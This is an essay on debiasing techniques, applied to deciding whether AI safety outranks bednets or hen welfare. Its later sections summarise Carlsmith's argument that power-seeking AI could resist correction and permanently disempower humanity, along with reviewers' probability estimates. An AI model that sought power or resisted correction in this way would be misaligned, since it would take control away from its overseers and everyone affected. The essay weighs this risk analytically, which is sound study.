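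The same difficulty affects evidence about the danger itself. When an AI system misbehaves in a test, this fits both the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and the claim that it will cause a series of smaller accidents, which developers will repair. Fifty more incidents of the same kind won't show which claim is right. It would be more useful to test something where the two claims differ, such as whether repairs that worked on one system still work on more capable ones.

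### Do the results apply to arguments about AI?

Hirt and Markman list other studies that found explanation bias, on topics including sporting events, elections and people's expectations of their own success at anagrams. In one study, people remained more confident a week later in theories they had explained. More recently, Tešić and Hahn wrote that research has consistently shown that explanations increase confidence. Most of these studies test the same idea with new materials rather than repeating the original experiments exactly. Many date from the 1970s and 1980s, when psychologists rarely registered their predictions in advance and journals preferred positive results, so the true effect may be smaller than the published one.

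Evidence for related effects varies in strength. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, covers 17 valid tests of whether imagining a childhood event makes people more inclined to believe that it happened, and 11 found a significant increase. The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is stronger. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, call that literature robust and cite work in which the effect lasted as long as a month. A person who defends a claim for an hour also repeats it many times, so in ordinary life it would be hard to tell whether the defense or the repetition had persuaded him.

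The effect in these experiments could be weaker or stronger for a contested question about AI. The Stanford students had no stake in firefighting and had thought about it for only a few minutes. The statistics student has read books on AI, knows people who disagree with him and can return to the question for months, so one hour of writing should move him less. But the case for worrying about AI consists largely of causal stories about the future, which is the kind of material these experiments used. The Stanford students also learned in the end that their evidence was worthless, while the statistics student may not find out for decades if his argument is wrong.

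Social pressure may matter as much as the writing exercise itself. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups easily get the impression that the arguments in favour of AI safety are "supposed" to be correct. Some skim the readings, notice that they are confused and leave believing the conclusion anyway. The post suggests that organisers invite disagreement and check whether participants can argue strongly for or against. Asking "whether" instead of "why" doesn't help much when everyone in the group knows the expected answer, or when one of the answers is frightening, as it was for the data scientist who wrote *How I failed to form views on AI safety*.

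Almost all the experiments measured how likely people thought something was, but a cause ranking depends on more than that. In the donor's invented calculation, the AI safety fund did 40 times as much good as it needed to match bednets. If writing the case had made her twice as optimistic about the research as she should be, the fund would still do 20 times as much good as it needed to. For someone whose two options were nearly equal, the same bias would determine the choice. People probably shift somewhat towards whatever they have just spent an hour defending, but nobody can say how large the shift would be for AI safety. A sceptic who spends the hour arguing that the danger is exaggerated should also shift towards that view.

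There is some evidence that knowing about the problem helps. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates false reports of success or failure at a task, then told them that the reports had been random. The opinions they had formed of their own ability often persisted. But when the experimenters also discussed with participants how such beliefs persist, the mistaken beliefs generally went away. The warning will probably help the student less, because those participants knew exactly which belief to correct and he doesn't.

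### Where "whether" falls short

The advice to ask whether, not why, resembles what Shlegeris (2020) told students in *How I think students should orient to AI*, which was to try to actually assess the arguments about AI safety and the proposals for achieving it. Assessing an argument requires being prepared to find that it fails, so students who follow this advice will be asking whether, even if they write down a question that begins with "why". But yes-or-no questions have defects too.

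The most serious problem with asking whether is that the answers hide degree. Two people may both say "yes, AI is an existential risk" when one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 60%, and they will disagree about almost everything that follows. Some people who took up Shlegeris's advice to "think through the entire problem" started a small forecasting workshop, where Kierans and the other participants practised stating concerns in a form they could attach probabilities to. One of their questions was how likely people are to solve AI safety by default unless they are "completely completely careless". This is better than asking whether AI safety is a real problem, though the forecasters would still have to agree on what counts as careless.

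A whether-question also draws attention to one answer. Hirt and Markman report considerable research in which merely specifying an outcome for people to think about made it seem more likely to them. "Is AI safety the most important problem?" names AI safety but none of the alternatives. The better question for a donor is usually "How much good would the next $10,000 do in AI safety, compared with bednets and with campaigns for hens?", which covers both the amount of good and the alternatives.

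Some people also find it stressful to leave the question open. Nanda felt he had to settle conclusively, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was useful. The stress almost made him give up on the field. It helped him to realise that he could try the work for a year and go back to finance if it didn't suit him. The student could likewise ask whether AI safety is promising enough to justify a summer internship, which he can answer with much less evidence.

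Once someone accepts the claim, asking "why" is more useful than asking "whether", because the reason determines what to work on. Nanda's standard question to researchers is why, concretely, their work reduces existential risk from AI. The question presupposes that the work does reduce the risk, but you still learn a lot if a researcher can't answer it.

A researcher may even want to deliberately assume that a claim is true. Nanda imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things, and a newcomer who might give each a 10% chance of being right. Nanda argues that the newcomer will get much more done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's views than by trying to act on all ten at once. This would be a poor way to find out who is right, and Nanda keeps his inside view separate from his overall judgment.

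### "What happens by default?" and "How can I do the most good?"

Some people who put AI safety first start by asking what will happen to the world if they don't intervene. If they expect AI to bring disaster soon, handing out bednets can seem absurd to them, because the disaster would wipe out the benefit.

This question brings up considerations that a comparison of charities can miss. If AI causes human extinction, earlier progress against malaria will not have led to anything lasting. If AI goes very well, it might end poverty faster than any donor could. Timing matters too. Money spent on preventing a disaster is useless after the disaster, while there will probably still be poor people to help in ten years, so someone who plans to support both causes has a reason to pay for AI safety first. (A child who would die of malaria this year can't wait for either outcome, which is a reason to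 do the opposite.)

But "by default" could mean either that nobody tries to prevent the disaster, or that everyone else carries on as planned and only the donor stays out. The donor's next dollar would be added to the second situation, which may be much safer than the first.

A terrible default also doesn't show that anyone can change it. If the donor thinks her gift can't, she would still focus on AI when asking "What happens by default?", but she would give to bednets when asking "How can I do the most good?" Her earlier calculation hardly depended on the initial chance of catastrophe, as long as that was at least 1%.

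Supporters of the default question add that neglecting AI safety by mistake would be much worse than neglecting global poverty by mistake. That holds if the money for AI safety would have had a reasonable chance of helping. If it would have paid for useless research, then funding AI safety is the worse mistake, because the money could have bought bed nets that saved children's lives. So the argument still needs an estimate of tractability, which the default question doesn't provide. To be fair, supporters should also ask the same question about every cause, since by default malaria will go on killing children and farmers will go on keeping hens in cages.

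### Five leading questions, rewritten

One simple way to remove a presupposition is to state both answers. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* does this in six of its seven sample claims, for instance that reducing the risk "is/isn't tractable" or that the world "could/couldn't coordinate to not build AGI". The other claim, that it is valuable to work on reducing the risk, appears only in the affirmative. The rewritten questions below also ask for an amount or a comparison where possible.

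| Leading question | What it takes for granted | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Why is AI safety the most important problem? | That it is | How much good would the next $10,000 do in AI safety, compared with malaria or caged hens? |
| Why does AI pose an existential risk? | That it does | How likely is AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? |
| When will AGI arrive? | That it will | How likely is AGI by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100? |
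| How can we stop AI companies from neglecting safety? | That they neglect it, and that "we" can stop them | Do AI companies spend less on safety than they should, and how much could outsiders change this? |
| Why worry about science fiction while children die of malaria? | That the danger is fictional, and that the worry costs children's lives | Where would this money go if not to AI safety, and how many deaths would it prevent in each place? |

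The fifth question is a sceptic's, and it is as loaded as the first. The student can test a question by showing it to someone who expects the opposite answer. If she can reply without first correcting it, the wording is probably fair. The reworded second question passes this test, but it still directs attention to AI alone. The student can deal with that by also estimating the chance of catastrophe from pandemics and nuclear war in the same sitting.

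## Does arguing both sides improve judgment?

Someone who spends an hour explaining why AI safety should come first will probably believe it a little more by the end. The obvious remedy is to spend part of the hour arguing the other side, as Karnofsky does when he switches sides between drafts. Psychologists have tested versions of this since the 1970s. It often helps, usually modestly, but some versions strengthen the original belief instead.

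### One good reason against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The first experiment had 73 paid volunteers, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, and 68 of them gave usable answers. Each person first answered ten questions by choosing an answer and stating a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For another ten questions, they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing.

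In the ordinary condition, people were 72.0% confident on average but right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they wrote down reasons, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, which cut their overconfidence to 2.8 points.

A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested which kind of reason had helped. People chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. The calibration score in the table is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right, so a perfect score is zero. Each cell gives the result without written reasons, then with them.

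| What people wrote | Number of people | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 66 | 9.8, then 9.4 | 0.020, then 0.018 |
| One reason against it | 55 | 7.4, then 5.2 | 0.015, then 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7, then 5.7 | 0.012, then 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues conclude that people's confidence judgments improved only when they wrote a reason against their answer, but the figures are less decisive. The calibration score improved by 0.006 in both groups that wrote a reason against, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the group that wrote nothing else. Even in that group, the fall in overconfidence was not significant on its own. The evidence is clearer that writing a supporting reason did not help, presumably because people think of those without being asked.

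Writing one reason on each side still looks like a weak exercise. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before they chose, and they didn't improve either. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both kinds, the reason against often just qualified the reason in favor. The statistics student does this if he writes "AI safety comes first because the stakes are enormous" and then "but perhaps the stakes are a little smaller than people say". He would be raising a separate objection if he wrote that nobody can tell whether past grants lowered the risk.

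People find it hard to write objections to their own answers. Koriat and colleagues asked one group of 66 people to do this, but had to exclude 11 of them because they wrote only or mostly reasons in favour.

People also had trouble using the objections they did write. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for the answer they chose (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason they gave for the other answer (0.00). Listing objections seems to have made people less confident in general, whether the objections were strong or weak. The student can guard against this by writing next to each objection how far his estimate would fall if it were correct.

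### Trying to be fair is not enough

*Evaluating ‘Pros’ And ‘Cons’* (1998) describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each read two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Both groups found more fault with the study they disliked and became more convinced of their original view.

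Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested instructions meant to prevent this bias in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined how people judge new evidence about a social issue, and the other how they test an impression of somebody's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible and others to consider the opposite. For the evidence, this meant asking whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite result. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected more of the bias than the appeal to fairness. Materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice also helped.

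Students who are told to be fair usually think they already are. Considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. If they read in a report that AI safety grants achieve a great deal, they can ask whether they would have complained about the small sample if the result had been that the grants achieve nothing.

Considering alternative explanations can also reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that it was predictable all along. Koriat and colleagues cite experiments from 1977 in which the bias shrank a great deal when people wrote a short account of how they would have explained an event that did not happen. Urging people to work harder or warning them about the bias did not reduce it. Roese and Vohs (2012) also conclude in their review, *Hindsight Bias*, that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias.

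In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked people to explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, and then to judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, as long as people found it plausible. Hirt and Markman's explanation is that people who have seriously considered one alternative start to think of others unprompted. This is useful for choosing between causes, because "AI safety comes first" has no single opposite. The donor could argue for bednets, for hen welfare, or for the view that AI is the most serious problem but her $10,000 won't affect it. Any of these might make her less attached to her first answer, but arguing for a cause she finds ridiculous probably won't.

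Listing counterarguments can also make people less influenced by a number someone else has suggested. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this on car experts who had to price a used car after hearing another person's figure. People's estimates usually move towards such a figure, which is called anchoring, but this happened less with experts who first listed arguments against it. A student who hears at a reading group that the chance of catastrophe is 10% could do the same by writing down why 10% might be wrong before settling on his own figure.

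### Guessing twice and taking the average

When many people estimate a quantity, their average is usually more accurate than a typical individual's estimate, because some guess too high and others too low. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to get some of this benefit from one person. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel for the dates of 40 historical events. Some students then had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too early or too late, and make a second guess. The control group guessed again without these instructions.

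For students who had argued against themselves, the average of their two guesses was 4.1% more accurate than their first guess, and 72% of them benefited from averaging, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. The control group's accuracy improved by 0.3%.

Averaging two guesses can reduce error even when the second guess is far off. Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, opened in 1850, 19 years too early. He then reflects that the canal mattered mainly to steamships, which became common later than he had assumed, and guesses 1880, 11 years too late. The average is 1865, only 4 years out. Any second guess between 1850 and 1926 would have brought the average closer to the truth than his first guess. But if he had reconsidered in the wrong direction and guessed 1820, the average would have been 1835, which is 34 years out.

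Averaging therefore helps most when the two guesses err in opposite directions, and it does not reduce an error they share. If both of the student's estimates of what safety research can achieve rely on the same optimistic lecturer, averaging them will leave him just as optimistic.

White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the Basel data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* and disputed that arguing with yourself adds anything. People who are free to guess again often repeat their first answer, perhaps because they sense that they can't improve on it, so their average is no better than their first guess. People told to contradict themselves change their answers more often. The difference between the two groups disappeared when White and Antonakis used measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people repeat an answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) responded by listing studies in which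 averaging several estimates from one person increased accuracy. The list includes White and Antonakis's own paper, so the dispute is mainly about the instruction to disagree with yourself, not about averaging.

Waiting is another way to get a second estimate that differs from the first. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that people gain more from averaging two estimates when some time passes between them. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that this is because people forget some of what led to their first answer. The student could write down his estimate, put it away for three weeks, and estimate again without looking at the first one.

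Averages are harder to interpret when the estimates differ by a large factor. The donor earlier assumed that $10 billion of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, against a break-even value of 0.025 points. Suppose she now assumes she was wrong and arrives at a second estimate of 0.01 points. The ordinary average of the two is 0.505, about twenty times the break-even value. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 0.1, or four times the break-even value. If she thinks each estimate has an even chance of being the true one, the ordinary average is right for comparing expected good. If she thinks both are rough estimates of a single quantity that she could easily misjudge by a factor of ten in either direction, the geometric mean is a better guess at that quantity. She would fund AI safety either way. But if her second estimate were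 0.0001 points, the geometric mean would be 0.01, which is below the break-even value, and she would fund AI safety only if she used the ordinary average. The dates in Basel differed by years rather than by factors of a hundred, so the experiment doesn't show which average she should use.

### Ten objections can be worse than two

Asking people for more counterarguments can increase their bias. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports two experiments on hindsight bias in which participants listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out otherwise. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who had to list ten found it difficult, and their bias increased. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the event could have gone differently.

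The same reasoning can undermine a favourable case. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who listed many thoughts about the outcome that had occurred came to think it less likely. In Sanna and Schwarz's (2004) summary, thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of 3 ways to succeed. If this holds for arguments about AI, a student who runs out of reasons after twenty minutes of Nanda's hour might finish it less convinced that AI safety comes first. The experiments on explanation would suggest the opposite.

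The effect of listing alternatives seems to depend on how people explain the difficulty of thinking of them. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have ended differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend went the other way. A newcomer to AI safety who can think of only three objections should therefore remind himself that he is new to the subject. The same goes for an AI researcher who can't think of much to say for bednets.

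The volunteers in Oregon wrote down every reason they could find, and this worked better than writing just one. But they averaged only about three per question, counting both sides, and could stop when they ran out. The trouble seems to come from having to fill a quota. A sensible rule is to write the two or three strongest objections, stop when the next one feels forced, and get the rest from people who know the subject better.

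These findings need more independent testing, since Sanna and Schwarz took part in most of the experiments. In one odd result, contracting the brow muscles while thinking about alternatives had the same effect as listing many of them. Other laboratories need to repeat that result before anyone relies on it. The advice to prefer a few strong objections doesn't depend on it, because weak ones waste time anyway.

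### Which side should go first?

The best-known evidence on order comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. People who own a mug typically demand about twice as much to sell it as other people would give up to get one. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007 that the two groups consider the same questions in a different order. In their account, people without a mug think first of reasons to prefer the money, while owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, which makes it harder for them to recall reasons to prefer the money.

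The researchers asked people to list their thoughts and scored the order on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every thought in the mug's favour came before every thought against it. Owners scored 0.62 and non-owners 0.26. The researchers then told people which kind of reason to list first. Changing the order could eliminate the gap in prices, and could also produce a similar gap among people who didn't own a mug. People listed more reasons for whichever side they considered first.

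Someone who writes "my case for AI safety" and then adds objections is in the owner's position, because he considers the side he favours first. By the time he gets to bednets, he has already given AI his best attention. Starting with the side he doesn't favour offsets this, but could also bias him the other way. Writing the cases on separate days and reversing the order for the second draft is safer. Two friends could also start from opposite sides and compare their lists. If they disagree mainly about whichever cause each wrote about second, the order may explain part of the disagreement.

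Koriat and colleagues found no effect when they reversed the order of the two sides, but they were testing whether people should write reasons before or after choosing an answer. Participants also wrote only one reason for each side, so writing the first side could not crowd out much on the second. The mug experiments show that order changes how people value a mug, but a mug has no correct price, so they can't show which order gives better valuations.

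### A critic who means it

Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who has to argue against the majority whatever she thinks. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists this among the techniques that can reduce overconfidence, citing a 1980 study by Charles Schwenk and Richard Cosier. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, thinks a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for somebody who actually disagrees.

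Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes a 2001 experiment by her group in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments attributed to three other people but written by the experimenters. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third, person B, either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. When B disagreed, the experimenters told participants either that this was B's true opinion or that B had been asked to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and noted which were the participants' own and which paraphrased the case or other people's comments.

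The sincere dissenter led people to think more about both sides, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held. In a second study, Nemeth's group measured the number and quality of solutions people came up with when they faced a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. The last comparison is surprising because that advocate believed what she was saying, and the main difference was that she had been assigned the role.

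In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a dissenter can free people from a unanimous majority even when the dissenter is wrong. But her experiments measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, not whether they reached the right answer, because a compensation case usually doesn't have one.

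Someone who writes both sides alone is his own devil's advocate, and he is also the judge. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and so judge them to be weaker. The student may therefore write a decent case for bednets and then demolish it with an energy he never applied to his case for AI safety. If possible, someone who gives to malaria charities should write that case, or at least correct his version. Failing that, he can use an essay by someone who holds the view. (A later section looks at what happens when real opponents answer each other.)

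An appointed critic may still be worth having when nobody in a group disagrees. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticises the plan, and others used dialectic inquiry, in which people build a rival plan from opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish. This suggests that a grantmaking committee short of time might do better to have someone draft a rival grant than to appoint a devil's advocate. The result doesn't show how either method compares with a sincere opponent.

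### How well does this work outside the laboratory?

The most relevant test for someone making a forecast about his own cause is discouraging. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) reports on 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial. Each named the minimum result they hoped to achieve and estimated their chance of achieving it, and the researchers checked the predictions once the cases were over. The lawyers were overconfident, and those who had listed reasons they might fall short were no better calibrated than the rest. Unlike the volunteers in Oregon, the lawyers were predicting the future and had professional reasons to care about being right. They had also probably thought about the weaknesses of their cases before anyone asked. A donor who has already read the main criticisms of AI safety may likewise gain little from writing them down again.

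Zenker (2018) tried a similar exercise on judges in Swedish courts. They read an invented case and decided how much a witness's previous conviction mattered for his credibility. Giving reasons on both sides slightly reduced bias among the professional judges and made no clear difference to the lay judges, but neither group was very biased to begin with.

*Known Unknowns* had people list relevant things they didn't know before they stated their confidence. This reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative, a form of counterarguing, and it lowered confidence only on topics where people had been too sure. The technique looks promising for a question like the value of AI safety grants, because so much of the relevant evidence is missing. A donor might list what the fund turned down last year, whether another funder would step in, and how anyone would notice if the research had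 failed.

Reviews of the wider literature are favourable but hard to apply. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* covers 87 studies of attempts to correct errors in judgments about health. It counts 60 as at least partly successful, but that count doesn't measure how large the improvements were. Its 36 cognitive strategies include considering the opposite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combines 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. These trials tested many kinds of training for students, so their average doesn't estimate what one page of counterarguments would do for the donor.

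Simmons (2025) raises a further problem with such averages in *Meaningless Means #4*. He argues that nobody should take them at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies, though he is criticizing the method in general and not this particular review. Here it seems better to look at a few individual experiments that resemble the decision at hand, even though the best comparison is then the lawyers, whose result was negative.

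### Questions nobody can mark yet

Koriat and colleagues know that people's judgments improved because they could check the answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in Italy. Herzog and Hertwig could likewise look up the dates in their study. Nobody can look up whether AI safety should come first. The lawyers eventually learned how their cases ended, but if there has been no catastrophe by 2050, that would fit both the view that safety research prevented one and the view that there was never much danger.

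In the Oregon experiments, a person who knew nothing would have said 50%, and most people were too sure, so lowering their confidence usually helped. With a small probability, it isn't obvious what lower confidence means. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, then raises it to 10% after writing the best case against his own view. He is less sure that catastrophe won't happen, but his estimate of the danger is five times as high, and he may now rank AI safety above bednets. A believer might go from 50% to 30% after the same exercise. It is encouraging that the two are closer together, but both could still be far from the truth.

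Some of the premises are value judgments, such as how much a hen's welfare matters relative to a human's, or how much to value people who don't exist yet. These judgments can never be checked against a known correct answer. Arguing both sides can show the donor a consideration she had overlooked or two beliefs of hers that conflict, but none of these experiments can show that it brings her closer to the right weight.

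She can still test the method on the parts of her argument that can be checked later. Before giving, she could estimate how likely the fund's main project is to publish its results within a year, and how likely it is to find another funder if her fund turns it down. She would write out the objections first for only half of these estimates. After twenty or thirty forecasts, she will have some idea whether arguing against herself makes her more accurate or only less sure.

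## What must be true for AI safety to be a leading priority?

Written out in full, the case for AI safety needs at least five claims:

1. Powerful AI may come soon.
2. It would change the world greatly.
3. It could go catastrophically wrong.
4. Work done now lowers the chance of that.
5. This work is short of people or money.

A donor can be no surer of the whole case than she is of the claim she doubts most.

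### How Shlegeris defends the links

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris calls an event a "big deal" if it would be silly to make concrete plans for the years after it, as it would be if aliens were going to invade next year. Whether AGI would be a big deal depends partly on its price. A machine that could do a person's intellectual work would change little at $500,000 an hour, but a great deal at $100, roughly what a trained professional costs in a rich country. Shlegeris quotes a very uncertain estimate that renting as much computing power as a brain uses would cost $6 an hour, and he does not expect AGI to stay expensive for long.

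By "soon" he meant within 50 years. One of his arguments used Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n failed attempts, the chance of success is 1/(n + 2) on the next attempt and m/(n + m + 1) over the next m attempts. People had been trying to build AGI for about 60 years. Counting each year as one attempt, the rule gives 1 in 62 for the following year and 45% for the following 50 (he said "around 40%"). The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each researcher's year of work is one attempt, the rule gives about 50% within ten years, because the field has grown so much. His own estimate was about 70% within 50 years.

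AGI also has to arrive before any other upheaval that would make work on it pointless. Among the alternatives, Shlegeris thought biological threats were the most likely to come first, followed by a group containing stable dystopias, nuclear war and brain emulation, with climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids further down. He expected AI to come before them all because many clever people build AI systems for a living and hardly any try to kill everyone with a virus. This argument is decent for engineered plagues but weaker for nuclear war, which can happen without anyone working towards it. When a student raised nuclear war, he replied by applying Laplace's law to the nearly 80 years the weapons had existed. But that law gives nuclear war a 38% chance over the next 50 years, not far below its figure for AGI, so someone who relies on it for AI can't use it to dismiss nuclear war.

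He called the claim that early work helps "kind of sketchy". Nobody needs to campaign for spaceships to carry enough food for the trip to Mars, because the people who build and board them don't want to starve. Anyone who thinks AI safety needs outside help has to explain why it is different. He also knew of only one technical problem that people had usefully worked on long in advance, designing codes that quantum computers can't break, and he suspected the cryptographers did it for fun.

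His main reply was that even some easier versions of the problem are unsolved. If someone handed him an infinitely fast computer, he wouldn't know how to use it safely to find a drug. Since real machine learning systems are harder to handle, researchers can start on the easier problem without knowing what AGI will look like. He also compared AI to an operating system for a satellite full of nuclear weapons, which is much easier to secure if the engineers consider security from the beginning.

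A safety solution helps only if developers use it. Shlegeris put the chance that they would above 50% if it added 10% to the cost and a developer could understand it in a day. He worried more about large differences in cost. Suppose a subtly dangerous system costs $10 billion, a safe one costs $100 billion, and both prices halve every year. Each developer would then have to wait about 3.3 years from when it could first afford the dangerous system until it could afford the safe one.

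### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most carefully itemised argument that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, focuses on what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

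His central idea is that power helps with almost any goal. A system whose goals differ slightly from ours may therefore try to gain power and resist correction, even if it doesn't hate humans. This would differ from a nuclear meltdown, which does a lot of damage but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as the argument proceeds.

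| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
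| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains how each premise could be false. Narrow tools might do most of the useful work, so that few people want a system that plans (premise 2). Training strongly against visible power-seeking might remove most of it (premise 3). Smaller failures might frighten people into acting before the damage reaches $1 trillion (premise 4), or even after it does (premise 5). He points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

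Carlsmith gave 5% as an unstable guess. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. About a year later, in May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The report also stops at the third claim in the donor's chain. Carlsmith says he doesn't discuss what anyone could do to reduce the risk, or how that would compare with work on other problems.

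### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy paid for outside reviews, which Carlsmith published in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* with each reviewer's probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. The table shows a selection of the estimates in per cent, with numbered columns corresponding to the premises above.

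| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Superforecasters (median), 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

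Thorstad's overall figure is about one in five million. At the other end, Soares reached 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* by assigning 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

Only a few of the sceptics thought powerful AI was far away. Thorstad and the superforecasters both gave premise 1 a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Thorstad disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about how hard it will be to build systems that don't seek power and whether a failure could become permanent. The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, but expected people to contain the failures. A student who reads only about when AGI will arrive is therefore studying a question on which many of these people roughly agree.

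The answers also depend on definitions. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems. An APS system needs to beat humans only at some powerful tasks, so it could arrive much earlier. If AGI did arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. That forecast covers a much longer period than Carlsmith's.

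### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety with Bostrom, rejects the whole method. His *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

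Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't fully imagine how the world would have to differ for the earlier stages to have happened. They forget that an event can happen without going through every stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

An invented example shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Seen from today, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the true chance of all six is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%. If the first few steps happen, AI is almost certainly hard to control, so the later steps are likely too.

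Multiplying the steps seems to have given some reviewers a lower figure than they would otherwise have guessed. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. Garfinkel's multiply to only 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He acknowledged that multiplying might have lowered the figure even if the argument does need every step.

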